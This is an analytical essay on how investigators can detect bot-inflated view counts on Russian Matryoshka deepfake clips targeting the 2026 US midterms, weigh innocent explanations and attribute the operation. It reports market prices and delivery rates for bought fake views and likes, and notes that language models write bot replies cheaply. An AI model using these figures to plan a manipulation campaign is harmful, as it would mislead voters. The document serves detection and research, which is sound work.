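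The mismatch is still good evidence of manipulation, since people normally have to see a video before they can like it. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), which tried to collect every TikTok post from one hour in April 2024, found an average of 2,533 views and 178 likes per post, or about 70 likes per 1,000 views. The post in ISD's screenshot had nearly 10,000 likes per 1,000 views. If the view counter updates more slowly than the like counter, the ratio could be off for a few minutes, so it's worth checking both counts again some hours later.

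The TikTok post had far too many likes for its views, while the X posts in October had far too few. An alert set only for low engagement ratios would miss the TikTok case. Data cleaning can also hide cases like it. Galeazzi and colleagues removed all posts with more interactions than views from their collections because they considered such records inconsistent. That was reasonable for a study of X's recommendation system, but in a bot investigation it would delete some of the clearest evidence.

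### Innocent explanations for a jump and a stop

Paid promotion is the innocent explanation that fits best. An advertiser buys a set amount of exposure, X shows the post until the money runs out, and the views then stop. People also tend to scroll past ads, so the post may get few likes. X confirms that promoted posts show view counts, and its developer pages describe a post's total as the sum of paid and unpaid views.

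The surest way to check for paid promotion would be the paid and unpaid view figures that X gives the account's owner, though the paid figures leave out promotion that another user bought from their own advertising account. X could settle the question from its billing records. Without X's help, an investigator can look for people who saw the post with an advertising label, and can consider whether paid promotion is plausible for the whole batch of posts. Someone would have had to set up and pay for a campaign for each of many short-lived accounts, and get each account past X's checks on advertisers.

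Paid promotion can do harm even without bots, because advertisements go to real people. If Matryoshka's operators had bought 200,000 displays from X, many more Americans would have seen the video than if bots had loaded it 200,000 times, and X would have taken money for it.

X's recommendation system could also cause a jump in views, a sharp slowdown and a poor engagement ratio if it briefly showed the video to many people who don't follow the account, then dropped it because they weren't interested. This is a weaker explanation for an almost complete stop, because some of those viewers would have reposted the video or sent it to friends, and a few more people would have found it through search. The number of views would also vary from post to post. If ten new accounts each get about the same number of views within an hour and then none, it's hard to see why a system that responds to viewers'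 behaviour would treat ten different videos so similarly.

X itself can also stop the count. For example, its moderators or software might identify a post as spam after an hour and stop showing it to people. The curve would then go flat even if every earlier view was real. The investigator should check whether the post is still up, whether it appears in search results, and whether X has put a notice on it. Likes and replies are the most helpful evidence here, because 200,000 real views would have produced some before X stepped in.

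A news site can embed a post in an article, where readers see it without visiting X. Those readers don't explain why a post has many views and few likes, because embedded posts "will not add to view counts", according to X's help page. Embedded posts did count when Twitter introduced public view counts in December 2022, as SoyaCincau's *Twitter now shows you view counts for each tweet* (2022) reported, and older guides may still give that rule.

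A popular article could still send people to X, where they would add views if logged in. The count would then normally rise over several hours as people read the article, and a search for the post's address should find the article.

A video's play count can easily be mistaken for evidence of fraud because it covers every post with the same video. A new post can start with 200,000 plays from other posts, then gain very few more and have hardly any likes of its own. This is the main reason to find out which count a report is quoting. If it's the play count, the investigator has to find the other posts that carry the video before drawing any conclusion.

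Enthusiastic users can also inflate a post's exposure. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) studied people on X who repost something, undo the repost and then repost it again, which puts the post back into their followers' timelines. The data covered about 4.4 billion reposts, over twelve months, of popular posts that X had classified as Japanese. The practice was rare, occurring in 0.2 per cent of user-post pairs.

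Repeated reposting would also produce a different curve, with extra views tending to come in steps over a day or more. The median gap between reposts was about nine hours, and only about 6 per cent of gaps were shorter than a minute. The later growth of a post's audience depended more on the estimated reach of the accounts that reposted it than on the number of repeats. An investigator looking for an innocent cause of a sudden jump should therefore check for reposts by large accounts before considering small accounts that repost repeatedly.

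Toya and colleagues also warn that behaviour alone can't distinguish between commercial spam, promotion, political manipulation and the efforts of one keen individual. The same applies to view counts. A strange curve can be good evidence that the views are false, but it doesn't identify who paid for them, because a seller of kitchen gadgets who buys views would produce the same curve.

### Testing a batch of posts

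Any of these explanations could account for one odd post. X carries so many posts that unusual curves must occur by chance every day, and anyone who searches for them will find some. The October claim is stronger because it concerns a series of posts, and the operators' regular daily schedule makes it practical to test them all.

The investigator should decide which posts to include before seeing their view counts, for instance by taking every clip that a known set of accounts publishes in one week. Choosing the posts with the most views would exaggerate the problem, since bots are most likely to have boosted those. The write-up should then give the number of posts examined and the number that showed the pattern. Other people can check a claim such as "Forty-one of 50 clips received at least 95 per cent of their first-day views in the first hour", but they can't check "Clips can reach up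 to 200,000 views" without the view-count readings behind it.

To combine the tests, running the same measurements on a comparison group, such as political videos of similar length from accounts of similar size, and counting how many show the whole combination is better than multiplying probabilities. If one ordinary post in 100 has such a high first-hour share and one in 100 has so few likes, multiplying would suggest that only one in 10,000 has both. That calculation is wrong because the two are related. An advertising campaign or a brief push from the recommendation system could cause both.

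The comparison group would show how often real posts fail the tests. Measuring how often false views pass them requires posts whose views are known to be false. Researchers can create these by buying views for a harmless post of their own and recording the count every minute. *Social Media Manipulation*, from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, already uses bought engagement to test whether platforms remove it. Because the researchers own the posts, they could also authorise access to X's hourly figures and compare those with the readings an outsider would get.

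## Where false views come from and what they cost

Matryoshka's operators could have produced the false views with their own accounts or bought them from a commercial service. The October reporting doesn't settle which. Meduza, summarising Bloomberg, attributed the high counts to "fake engagement" without naming a supplier. The Insider had evidence in September that the accounts posting the clips belonged to Matryoshka, but the views could still have come from somewhere else.

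### What each source would leave behind

Operators who run their own bots can send them all to a new post as soon as it goes up. They have little reason to boost anyone else, so the same accounts should appear under one Matryoshka post after another and seldom elsewhere, apart from some filler to make them look like ordinary people. The accounts may also have done other jobs for the operation. In the Swedish campaign, the accounts that inflated the numbers had previously sent fakes to newsrooms, which suggests that the operators reused them.

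A commercial service sells followers, likes, views and comments in fixed packages to anyone. The same bots are used for many customers, so their past activity tends to be a mix of cryptocurrency, shops and politicians from several countries. The counts on different posts may cluster around the package sizes, and the purchase may leave a payment record.

Some suppliers generate false views on other people's computers. OODA Loop's *Hackers Manipulated Ratings of Pro-Russian Videos* (2015) describes how hackers took over victims' computers and made them invisibly load propaganda videos and advertisements, raising the view counts of both. The mix of propaganda and advertising suggests a paid service, although the hackers could have had political motives of their own.

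Telling these sources apart is hard because X doesn't show who viewed a post. Since June 2024, only a post's author has been able to see which accounts liked it. Investigators can still identify a bot network through reposts and replies, which show account names. The midterm clips had almost no reposts, which made their view counts suspicious but also left researchers with few accounts to examine.

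Earlier research on Matryoshka doesn't settle where the false views come from either. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* refers to "hired amplification networks on X", which suggests a commercial source. ISD's *Stolen voices* covers 135 items from the first three months of 2025, all but one of which relied heavily on "a bot network" for likes and shares, but that network may or may not have been hired. Recorded Future listed hijacked social media accounts alongside automated networks in 2024. The operators may well combine several of these sources.

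### Buying engagement to test the platforms

The best public evidence on the commercial market comes from researchers who bought from it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest in a series of experiments that NATO StratCom COE began in 2019. Between September and November 2025, the researchers ran 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts. They ordered followers, likes, views, shares and comments for these posts from ten providers, so they knew the engagement was false.

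The deliveries included 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. These add up to 99,045, so the published total of over 100,000 units probably includes followers as well. Excluding views, which don't show account names, the 30,011 fake accounts identified behind the deliveries each supplied only about 2.4 likes, comments or shares on average (71,392 / 30,011). Someone who studies one customer's posts may therefore see each bot only two or three times, and has to read the bot's own profile to learn what else it promotes.

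The researchers checked how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and how many of the accounts the platforms had removed after five.

| Platform | False engagement left after four weeks | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 43.41% | 82% |
| YouTube | 56.20% | 55% |
| TikTok | 68.13% | 4% |
| VKontakte | 70.35% | 96% |
| Facebook | 79.40% | 39% |
| Instagram | 84.03% | 22% |
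| Bluesky | 100% | 55% |

(The TikTok figure is uncertain, since the study's text gives 83.13 per cent and its table 68.13.)

X removed more of the false engagement than any other platform and improved on the previous year, when 61.91 per cent remained. But when the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, X removed only 2.5 per cent of them. The 43.41 per cent figure covers all types of engagement, so it doesn't show how many false views X deducted. Deleting a fake account doesn't necessarily remove its engagement. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place.

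The evidence is better for YouTube, which corrects its view counts when it decides that some views were artificial. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022) followed these corrections on a thousand French channels for a year and a half. YouTube removed views from more than half of the videos, mostly late in a video's life, so a high count can influence viewers long before the platform lowers it. False views alone also don't show that a video is part of an influence operation, because half of those French videos can't plausibly have been propaganda.

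Tracing payments might identify a service's customers, but it is difficult. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten cryptocurrency payments from the experiment and could reliably trace only four to the provider. The other six went through payment platforms that pool many people's money. One provider, which probably operates from Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments since September 2023, averaging roughly $390. Its income was very high in 2024 and fell sharply after that year's elections. That would fit political demand, but the payments don't show who the customers were or what they bought.

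### The price of 200,000 views

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 would buy 156,000 false views on X. At that price, 200,000 views would cost:

200,000 × €10 / 156,000 = €12.82

The €12.82 for 200,000 views is a market price from autumn 2025, and nobody has published a record of a purchase by Matryoshka's operators. The cost could be higher if some of the views never arrived. Across all platforms, about 76.5 per cent of the engagement the researchers ordered had arrived after 72 hours. If X views fell short by the same proportion, a buyer would need to spend €12.82 / 0.765, or about €17, to get 200,000. If the buyer also wanted 200,000 views to remain after four weeks, and X removed views at the same rate as other engagement, the cost would be €12.82 / 0.4341, or about €30.

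Buying views for a whole campaign would still be cheap. At the reported rate of five to ten clips a day, the operators would have published 280 to 560 clips in eight weeks. Buying 200,000 views for each clip, at €12.82 per clip, would cost about €3,600 to €7,200. This estimate is probably too high, because 200,000 was the maximum reported and the operators may not have kept that pace for all eight weeks.

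Using their own bots could initially cost the operators a similar amount. In the StratCom data, a ready-made fake X account cost about 1.3 euro cents, so 1,000 accounts would cost €13. Each account could load the post 200 times to supply the 200,000 views, and the operators could use the accounts again for the next clip. They would also have to pay for software and staff, and replace the accounts that X removed. But both methods are cheap enough that it is hard to tell from the operators' budget which one they used.

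The StratCom orders often took days to arrive, but the midterm clips got their views within an hour, so those views don't look like a typical order. This is weak evidence against a commercial service, because StratCom's average delivery time includes likes and comments, and providers may deliver views much faster.

Advertising costs more than buying false views. In a separate test, the researchers spent €130 on ads across five platforms and received 206,234 views and 200 likes. At that rate, 200,000 views would cost about €126, roughly ten times the price of the same number of false views on X. The researchers expected the ad views to come naturally, from people the platforms showed the ads to.

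### Why a believable reply is harder to fake

The researchers also paid €121 for 17,442 false comments on their advertisements, or about 0.69 cents per comment, which is 108 times the price of a false view on X. The comparison is rough because most platforms received far fewer comments than ordered, while Instagram received more than three times as many. On X, only about a quarter had arrived after three days, so a comment there may well have cost more than the average.

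The price of likes is less certain. The study gives €252 as the cost of both the main experiment and the advertising test, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. If €252 is right for the main experiment, its 37,814 likes cost at most 0.67 cents each on average, even if all the money went on likes. DW's *How social media is manipulated* reports a higher price of about two cents each for likes that Leonid Slutsky, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of Russia's lower house of parliament, bought from a promotion site. At Metricool's average rates, a post with about 200,000 views would have some 2,400 likes. These would cost up to €16 at the StratCom price and €48 at the Russian site's price, so the likes alone could cost more than the views.

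Much of the difference comes from the number of accounts a seller needs. One account can add many views to a post but only one like, so 2,400 likes require 2,400 accounts, and the seller has to replace any that X's moderators remove. Prices in 2025 fit this explanation, as the standard package of likes, comments, views and followers for X became the most expensive of any platform, while the price of views on X fell.

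A reply also exposes the account that posted it. Readers can see the account's name, picture, age, followers and earlier posts, judge whether the reply makes sense under that video, and answer it. A bot that joined last week and posts only about cryptocurrency won't convince many of them that an ordinary voter is worried about Senator Ossoff's taxes. A credible account needs a history and some real followers, which take time to acquire. Hijacking someone's account is faster, but the owner may notice and take it back.

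AI has removed one of these obstacles, since a language model can write a fitting reply in any major language for almost nothing. In an analysis for the StratCom study, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, describes bots joining real conversations by leaving short comments under posts by journalists and influencers. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra judged that 22 per cent of 3,622 profiles in the online discussion were fake. Many of the fake profiles had AI-made pictures and plausible local names. Replies are weaker evidence of a real audience than they were a few years ago, but they still give an investigator more to check than views do.

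### The Chinese-language network of November 2024

Investigators had far more to examine during the 2024 US election. On 4 and 5 November, X accounts that had never posted before published Matryoshka's fake FBI and news videos about election fraud. Each video had fewer than 7,000 views when DFRLab checked. One post had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. Others had more than 100 reposts and likes, and nearly all the accounts DFRLab could see liking or reposting them appeared to belong to a single bot network.

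DFRLab then read the bots' profiles. Most of their posts promoted cryptocurrency schemes. The bots had also spread a deepfake of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs, and a picture of a scholar who defended China's claim to the South China Sea. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had traced both to a covert Chinese campaign. Other posts attacked Young Kim, a Republican congresswoman from California, or advertised, in Chinese, services that sell fake amplification.

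DFRLab concluded that the overlap suggested "potential cooperation" between Russian-aligned and Chinese-aligned groups, but said it had no evidence of coordination between the two governments. It didn't discuss whether Matryoshka's operators had hired the network.

Hiring explains the mix of posts better than cooperation does. Cooperation would account for the pro-China posts appearing beside Russian election fakes, but not for the cryptocurrency schemes, which made up most of what the bots posted. A service with many customers would produce all of it, and the bots were already advertising such services. In 2025, researchers at NATO StratCom COE saw a similar mixture among bots that they knew were for hire. These bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, but on X they also reposted attacks on the Biden administration and the Democratic Party. In its previous experiment,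 the centre had found bots both promoting and countering stories about Joe Biden, Harris and Trump.

It seems unlikely that bots reposted the Matryoshka videos just to look like ordinary users, as they do with unrelated material. The videos came from new accounts with no earlier posts, and it's hard to see why so many bots would pick the same obscure post by chance.

The evidence that the Russian operation hired the bot network is still circumstantial. DFRLab found no payment, order or statement from a seller. The advertisements for amplification could have come from another customer of the network, and a group that works for the Chinese state could promote cryptocurrency to earn money on the side. If someone did place an order, it may have gone through a middleman, so the people running the bots may not have known they were working for a Russian operation.

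The 2024 evidence is also about likes and reposts, not views, so it can't show who supplied the views two years later. But there were already signs of inflated views during that election. BBC's *FBI issues warning over two fake election videos* describes clips that had tens of thousands of views on X but very few comments, posted by accounts with few followers. The BBC took these as signs that bots were raising the counts.

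Researchers could repeat DFRLab's check on the few accounts that reposted the 2026 clips. If those accounts also promote cryptocurrency and foreign politicians, a commercial service probably supplied the reposts and may have supplied the views too. If they have boosted only Matryoshka's posts for months, they are more likely to belong to the operation. X could find out directly from its own records of which accounts loaded the videos.

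## Attributing the videos and the bots

Attribution is a reasoned judgement about who made or ran something, with a stated degree of confidence. Coverage of the midterm videos often made several attributions at once. Bloomberg's feature opened, as Political Wire quoted it, with the statement that "Russian disinformation operators are deploying an army of bots". For that to be right in every respect, and for the campaign to be "state-backed" as well, four things have to be true:

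- Matryoshka's operators made the clips.
- The same operators control the accounts that inflate the view counts.
- The operators work from Russia.
- The Russian state directs them.

Who made the clips, who ran the bots, and whether a state directed the work are questions that each need their own evidence. For example, a private group in Moscow could make the clips on its own initiative and rent bots from a seller in another country. The evidence is strongest for the origin of the clips and weakest for state direction.

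### Connecting the clips to Matryoshka

Most of the evidence about the clips comes from Antibot4Navalny. The group gave The Insider links to the original posts of the first 16 videos. The Insider wrote that the links confirmed the accounts belonged to Matryoshka, but didn't explain which features of the accounts showed this. Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub also examined the campaign, according to Shalev. The attribution of the first 16 clips is very likely correct, because they resemble the operation's earlier work in many ways. Later clips need checking one by one, since anyone can use the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals.

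The most direct method is to look for accounts from earlier Matryoshka campaigns. The investigator lists the permanent ID number of every account that posted or reposted a clip, since handles can change, and compares the list with accounts from those campaigns. A large overlap is strong evidence if those accounts boosted little besides Matryoshka's posts, but much weaker if they belong to a network hired by many customers.

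Matryoshka's operators make this comparison difficult. Nazari and Smirnova describe accounts that publish or amplify a single item and then go dormant, and a new account of that kind can't appear on an older list. Investigators then have to compare profile pictures, descriptions and posting habits, which takes more judgement. Nazari and Smirnova note that X's API, the interface through which software requests data, is enough to track parts of the operation, so other researchers could repeat some of this work if they had the account names.

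Shared templates and scripts are another kind of link. In the Swedish campaign, each post summarised the story in one sentence and tagged several news organisations, and the videos usually combined stock footage, captions and ominous music. The midterm celebrity clips used the slogan "All Democrats Are Criminals", which soon appeared under a different logo. Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026) debunked clips on 24 September that paired the slogan with New York Times branding.

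One team working from a template would probably produce that, but so could a copycat, because news reports had published the slogan by 12 September. Shared details that nobody has published, such as the same music file or the same mistake in the captions, are better evidence. If a clip contains a line from the script before any journalist has quoted it, its maker probably had access to the script.

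Synchronised posting is easy to overrate as evidence of coordination. If three unrelated accounts each post once at a random minute of the day, the chance that all three posts fall within ten minutes of one another is about 3 × (10 / 1,440)² = 0.00014, or 1 in 7,000. But 1,000 such accounts form about 166 million possible sets of three, so a search for synchronised posts would find some 24,000 sets that posted together by chance.

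Accounts outside a bot network can also post at the same time, because people react to the same news and companies schedule their posts. Timing is persuasive evidence when the same accounts repeatedly post the same material together, but even then it mainly shows that someone is coordinating them. Timing alone can't identify Matryoshka, because Doppelgänger's personas also posted in synchronised waves in October.

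Stolen identities can also connect accounts. *Operation Overload - Matryoshka's Next Layer*, a Clemson study (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026), describes accounts observed in January and February 2025 on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. The operators had taken the identities of moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, who had accounts on X but had not yet joined Bluesky. There was therefore no genuine Bluesky profile to expose the copy. The fake accounts promoted right-wing German politics before that year's federal election.

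An investigator can repeat this check by searching for the profile picture, finding the real person's page at a university or political party, and asking whether they run the account. One stolen identity shows only that one account is fake. A group of stolen identities is more informative if the victims are similar kinds of people and the accounts all promote the same videos.

CheckFirst has also connected the operation's material to channels on Telegram, a messaging app popular in Russia. If a channel publishes a clip several minutes before it appears on X, the channel's owner may have received it from the operators, whereas an owner who publishes it hours later may simply have copied it. Odessa Journal, summarising ISD's research, reported that the operation's Telegram audience is mainly Russian-speaking. That fits a Russian operation, although many Russian speakers live outside Russia.

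Antibot4Navalny's members are anonymous, so readers can't look up their training, funding or political ties. The group's record partly makes up for this, since AFP, The Insider and Clemson's researchers have all used its leads. The Clemson study names its authors and explains how they identified the accounts. But they began with help from Antibot4Navalny and another watchdog, dTeam, so their discovery wasn't fully independent.

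Because The Insider withheld the links to the posts, readers can't test the attribution. Antibot4Navalny could instead give several research groups the account IDs, posting times and saved copies of the posts, and ask each group to judge the accounts separately.

### Connecting the bots to the operators

It's harder to say who controls the bots, because X hides which accounts viewed a post and the midterm clips had few reposts. The Swedish posts had between 263 and 397 reposts each, which gave researchers more account names to examine. Nazari and Smirnova treat the amplifying accounts as a regular part of Matryoshka.

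The operators very probably arranged the fake views on the midterm clips. Few outsiders would have a reason to boost many obscure clips, though a prankster or sympathiser might boost one. The operators may own the bots or have hired them, and Bloomberg's word "deploying" fits either.

One group can also make a video that another amplifies. DFRLab's *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024) linked the election-fraud videos of November 2024 to Matryoshka because the posts "highly resemble" Matryoshka's earlier ones, not because of the network that boosted them.

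### Whether the operators are in Russia

"Russian" can describe where the operators live, their nationality or whose interests they serve. Most of the public evidence is about whose interests they serve. For three years, the operation has attacked Ukraine and its supporters in one election after another. DFRLab notes that CheckFirst and Reset Tech attributed it to Russia. Nazari and Smirnova report that German authorities have also identified Matryoshka activity before three state elections and before local elections in Lower Saxony.

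It is easier to recognise the operation's work than to locate the people who do it. Deilmann (2026), in *Gekaufte Mehrheit*, an article for the German campaign group Campact, points out that many networks that spread disinformation on the Kremlin's behalf, or in its interest, operate outside Russia. An operation can also employ foreigners inside Russia.

Login records, payment data or material from the operators' own devices would be better evidence of location. Investigators sometimes estimate working hours instead, by plotting when accounts post and looking for a regular night-time gap. This method is unreliable for Matryoshka because its operators published the midterm clips at fixed times, which software can schedule. Moscow also shares its time zone with Istanbul and Riyadh. Matryoshka is probably a Russian operation, but less is known about where its staff work.

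### Whether the Russian state directs them

Writers use several terms for the state's role, with different meanings. A "state-aligned" group has aims that match the government's. A "state-backed" group gets money, protection or other help from the government. If the state directs a group, officials choose its targets or approve its work.

Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) linked to Bloomberg's feature with a summary that began "State-backed Matryoshka campaign". The Insider calls the network "Kremlin-linked". In August, Nazari and Smirnova described the activity as the work of "Russian state or state-aligned actors", though they considered the operators unidentified.

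The public evidence on Matryoshka includes no payment, order or named official, so "state-aligned" is the strongest description it supports with any confidence. State backing is plausible even if the operators' names are unknown, since an operation like this could hardly run from Russia for three years if the authorities objected. But the authorities could have tolerated it without directing it.

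A leak about Storm-1516 in November 2026 contained the kind of evidence missing for Matryoshka. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reported on data from the devices of John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Russia whom the EU had already sanctioned over the campaign. The data confirmed that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank with government ties, had financed Dougan's activity.

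In 2022 and 2023, Dougan's associate Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent proof of payment for running Dougan's fake websites. Earlier media reports had said Khoroshevsky belonged to Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The payments predate the 2026 videos and don't show who ordered any of them. Hackers can also alter what they publish, but other investigators can check the names, dates and transactions in the leak.

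### What the classified assessment adds

Meduza's headline for its article about the classified US report combined the celebrity deepfakes with the statement "U.S. intelligence says Russia is behind it." That goes further than Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes did in public. They described a Russian campaign against Democrats, but did not name Matryoshka or any other operation in the remarks reported by Landay (2026), in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, and Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*.

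Warner and Himes had requested the briefing from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They said Russia was waging the same kind of online campaign that US agencies tracked in 2016, 2020 and 2024, but that they couldn't give details because the material was classified. Himes called it "the same old, same old". According to Matishak, both men hedged on how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been.

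When Warner mentioned AI-made advertisements against James Talarico and Jon Ossoff, he was referring to news reports, as Landay makes clear, not to anything he had learned in the briefing. A journalist who quotes Warner as official confirmation of those reports would be counting the same evidence twice.

The assessment may well discuss Matryoshka in its classified text. The public has only a description by two Democrats of a document about attacks on their own party. That description supports the view that the Russian government was trying to harm Democrats, but it doesn't establish who made the celebrity clips. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, found no statement naming Russia from Clayton, the FBI or the US cybersecurity agency CISA by the night before the election. CISA had publicly identified some videos as Russian in earlier election cycles.

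### Denials and the teenager with a gaming PC

The Russian embassy in Washington didn't immediately respond to Reuters on 21 October or to the Associated Press a week later. Both agencies added that Russia had denied interfering in US elections in the past. The Stochastic Parrot found a Kremlin denial from the state news agency TASS, but it was dated 17 July, weeks before the first celebrity clips. The comparison of 18 outlets included no Russian reply to the Matryoshka finding, so it would be wrong to cite the July statement as a denial of these clips. A general denial is also weak evidence, because a government would probably issue one whether or not it was responsible.

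Greenfield objected that a teenager with a powerful gaming PC could have made the clips. He also thought that most of the actors were obscure and that nobody had seen the videos. But a teenager would have needed control of Matryoshka's accounts, or an imitation good enough to fool people who had followed the network for years.

The idea that someone other than Matryoshka made the videos is far-fetched for 16 clips in two days, but more plausible for a single clip from late October. By then, anyone could have copied the hashtag, logo and style from news reports. The small audience doesn't help identify the maker, because Matryoshka's earlier campaigns also attracted few real viewers.

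The objection is stronger against the claim that a government must be behind the campaign. Voice cloning is cheap, and 200,000 false views cost about €13 in 2025, so neither the number of clips nor their view counts implies a state budget.

### Telling Matryoshka from Storm-1516

The October videos about Talarico and Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, help distinguish two Russian operations with the same targets. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) describes how the Talarico video spread. In September someone created an X account under a real man's name and photograph, then waited a month. On 20 October the account posted a video of a supposed former student, who falsely accused Talarico of assaulting him in 2012, when Talarico was a teacher in San Antonio.

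Fifteen bots shared the video at once. A right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it, and the video had more than 500,000 views by the next day. One post eventually passed 1.3 million views. The man whose identity the operators had stolen told Lead Stories that the person in the video was "not me", and San Antonio police had no report of an assault.

Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516 with high confidence on 21 October. According to Shalev, the same group had used the same story against Tim Walz, Kamala Harris's running mate, in 2024. Storm-1516's link to the Russian state is better documented than Matryoshka's. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes the operation as "publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence".

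| | Matryoshka's midterm clips | Storm-1516's Talarico video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person on screen | A celebrity, or nobody in the fake news items | An invented witness with a stolen identity |
| Apparent source | CNN, ABC, CBS or another news outlet | The witness's own account |
| Accusation | Short and often general | One detailed story about one candidate |
| How it spread | Many clips, with bots inflating the views | Bots first, then a large right-wing account |
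| Public evidence of a state link | Mainly the interests it serves | Attribution to military intelligence, later supported by leaked data |

Appearance alone is not a reliable way to sort the clips. The Brown video imitates a newscast, so a reader glancing at the table might attribute it to Matryoshka. The Associated Press, in the report that MPR News carried, found that the video used pictures of former Brown staff members, including Haya Akbik, a former intern. Akbik said the claims the video attributed to her were "completely made up".

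Linvill thought the Brown and Talarico videos were likely the work of Storm-1516. He had found that accounts sharing the recent material had previously shared Storm-1516 videos. This is good evidence, but it concerns the distributors more than the makers, so "likely" is a sensible degree of confidence. Storm-1516 also relies on a network of influencers, according to Hock. Someone who regularly shares its videos could share another group's as well.

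In the same report, Hany Farid concluded that AI had probably generated or altered both videos, and called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake". His analysis helps to show that the videos are false, but not who made them.

Stolen identities don't distinguish the two operations either, since Matryoshka's operators used them on Bluesky. The combination of accounts, storyline and route to an audience points to one operation or the other.

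### The Yandex strikes

In October, a false inference about Russian bots drew far more attention than most careful attributions do. Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centres between 7 and 11 October. X users then claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of the German party AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Graphika found that six of the most popular posts drew a total of 6.3 million views.

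The public dashboard Cloudflare Radar recorded a fall in automated traffic from Yandex's network to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. Most of that traffic came from Yandex's search crawler, which doesn't post on X. The claim that the strikes had silenced Russian bots rested roughly on this fall, the fact that the bots are also automated, and the impression that social media was calmer. One version of the chart with 674,000 views had a Reform UK logo beside it, although the chart contained no data about the party.

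Graphika tested the claim by counting posts and active accounts in the communities that people said had gone quiet. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts. A week earlier, 1,037 accounts had published 42,040. The number of posts had therefore fallen by:

(42,040 − 40,365) / 42,040 = 4.0%

The analysts compared two Sundays to avoid mistaking an ordinary weekend lull for the effect of a drone strike. The Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent over the previous 11 weeks, so a fall of 4 per cent was unremarkable. None of the communities in the viral claims lost their active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

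A chart from Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had suggested much larger falls in activity around the AfD, of 30 and then 56 per cent. It named no platform or source, so others could not check it. Zdechovský wrote that the falls would be telling if confirmed. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day and wrote in its headline that pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity had collapsed.

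DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, examined the reasoning behind the theory that the bots had gone silent, which Zelensky and other prominent politicians had promoted. Much of the apparent support for it was people's impression that social media had become more pleasant. DiResta separated those impressions from measurements of what had changed, and warned that such claims are harder to check as researchers lose access to platform data.

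Graphika's figures don't rule out Russian accounts in the AfD or MAGA communities. An operator in Moscow can rent a server in another country, and bots on that server would have kept posting through the strikes. The figures also provide no specific information about Matryoshka. To test whether the strikes affected it, someone would have to count its new posts each day before and after 7 October and compare any fall with the normal variation in earlier weeks.

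## Estimating how many people were reached

When bots have inflated a post's view count, investigators have to estimate its reach from a measure the bots didn't fake. Likes are the obvious candidate for the midterm clips, because the operators added huge numbers of views without adding likes to match.

### Working back from the likes

The invented post from the earlier tests has 200,300 views and 15 likes. Suppose that ordinary posts get 5 likes per 1,000 views, and that all 15 likes came from real people. The number of real views is then:

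15 / 0.005 = 3,000

On these assumptions, only about 1.5 per cent of the displayed views were real.

The estimate depends heavily on the rate of 5 likes per 1,000 views, which is a guess. At Metricool's published average of about 12 likes per 1,000 views, the post's 15 likes would imply roughly 1,240 real views. A tenth of that rate, to allow for an audience of strangers, would imply about 12,400. A fair estimate for this post would therefore be between 1,000 and 12,000 real views, with the assumed rates stated next to it.

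Chance also adds some uncertainty, because 15 likes is a small count. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 25 likes, or 1,700 to 4,900 real views at 5 likes per 1,000. Uncertainty about the like rate produces a wider range, so a better baseline would improve the estimate more than a more exact count of likes. The best baseline would come from political videos posted by small accounts on X in the same month.

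Some people will also have seen the post more than once. If the average viewer saw it 1.2 times, 3,000 real views would have come from 2,500 people. Some of them will have scrolled past without hearing any of it.

### When the likes are false too

False likes make the estimate too high. At 5 likes per 1,000 views, every ten false likes add 2,000 views to the estimate. If ten of the hypothetical post's 15 likes were false, the estimate would be 3,000 views when the real number was about 1,000.

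If all 15 likes were false, the formula gives zero real views, which is too precise. At a rate of one like per 200 views, a post with 600 real views still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting no likes, because 0.995^600 ≈ 0.05. Having no real likes therefore suggests that a post had fewer than about 600 real views, but doesn't show that nobody saw it.

This problem affects real Matryoshka posts. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026) examined 269 posts that ISD had collected before Germany's state and municipal elections that September. One had 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments, and was the only post from an account with two followers. At 5 likes per 1,000 views, the 405 likes would imply 81,000 real views, and an investigator might conclude that most of the audience was genuine.

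The missing comments make 81,000 real views very hard to believe, because at Metricool's average rate that many would draw about 76 replies. Maristany de las Casas also used Brandwatch, a social media monitoring tool, to track the likes on one Matryoshka post, and all of them arrived in a single spike within an hour of publication. Likes from real people would have continued to arrive for as long as people were seeing the post.

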